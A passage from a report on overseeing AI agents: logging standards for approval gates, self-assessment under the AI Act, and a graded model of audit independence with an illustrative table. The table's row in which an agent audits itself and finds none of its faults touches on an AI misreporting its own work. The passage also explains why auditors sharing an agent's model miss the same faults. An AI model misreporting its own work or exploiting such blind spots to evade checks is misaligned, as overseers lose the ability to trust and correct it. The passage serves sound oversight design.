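Detailed records can also help the operator. Ge and colleagues describe how users complained that Anthropic's research agent missed readily available information. The developers could not tell whether the cause was poor searches, poor choice of sources or failing tools until they added tracing to the live system. A firm may therefore need some of the same records to fix its own agent.

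### Documentation and logging standards

The procedure requires both configurations to be in a form that a program can compare, which current standards do not ensure. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, NIST AI 300-1, with templates for public documentation of AI. The templates cover datasets and models but leave whole systems to future work. As Zhao and colleagues point out, they therefore have no defined field for approval gates, where a person must agree before an action runs, or for execution policies, which determine which actions may run.

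In comments submitted to NIST in September 2026, Zhao proposed that the documentation state what determines whether an action requested by a model takes effect, and list the exact versions of the tool definitions used with each model. NIST allows specialised profiles to add fields to its templates, so an industry could agree on such fields. Without an agreement, two operators could both follow the templates but describe their approval steps in incompatible ways, or omit them.

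An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage on 28 August 2026. A European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was under approval in late September. Zhao and colleagues could not obtain either text to assess whether the standards would require logging the arguments of each action. They want future guidance to name a second, independent writer for every class of consequential action, and to bind each approval to the exact arguments a person approved.

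### Who carries out the review

Article 43 of the AI Act lets providers of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III assess their own compliance without an outside body, including when they reassess a system. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) normally requires independent outside evaluators, but it waives this requirement for models that are similarly safe or safer. A developer that classifies its new model as similar can therefore skip the outside evaluation that might have contradicted that classification.

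Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that independence is a matter of degree. They grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an audit gets a 0 if the auditor uses the same model, tools and hosting as the agent it audits, even if a regulator appointed the auditor.

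The worked example is an invented purchasing agent with four types of fault, including a duplicate invoice and an altered log. Of the faults the agent missed, the table gives the share that each audit would find and report.

| Audit | Control, components, evidence | Overall grade | Average share found | Worst type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
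| Internal team, using the same family of model | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 0% |
| External firm, using the agent's family of model | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| External firm, with separate components and attested evidence | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 83.7% | 77.3% |
| Auditor appointed by a regulator, otherwise the same | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 93.0% | 85.9% |

These percentages follow from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, such as a 60 per cent chance that an internal team reports what it finds, not from measurements of real audits. The calculation mainly illustrates that an auditor that uses the same model as the agent can have the same blind spots, so adding more auditors of the same kind may help very little.

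A solver or automata checker has an advantage here because it contains no language model and anyone can rerun it. But if the reviewer and the operator use the same faulty export of the gateway's rules, or the same mistranslation of a policy, they will get the same wrong result. An independent reviewer should therefore get the rules directly from the gateway and translate the policies separately, even when rerunning the operator's own comparison.
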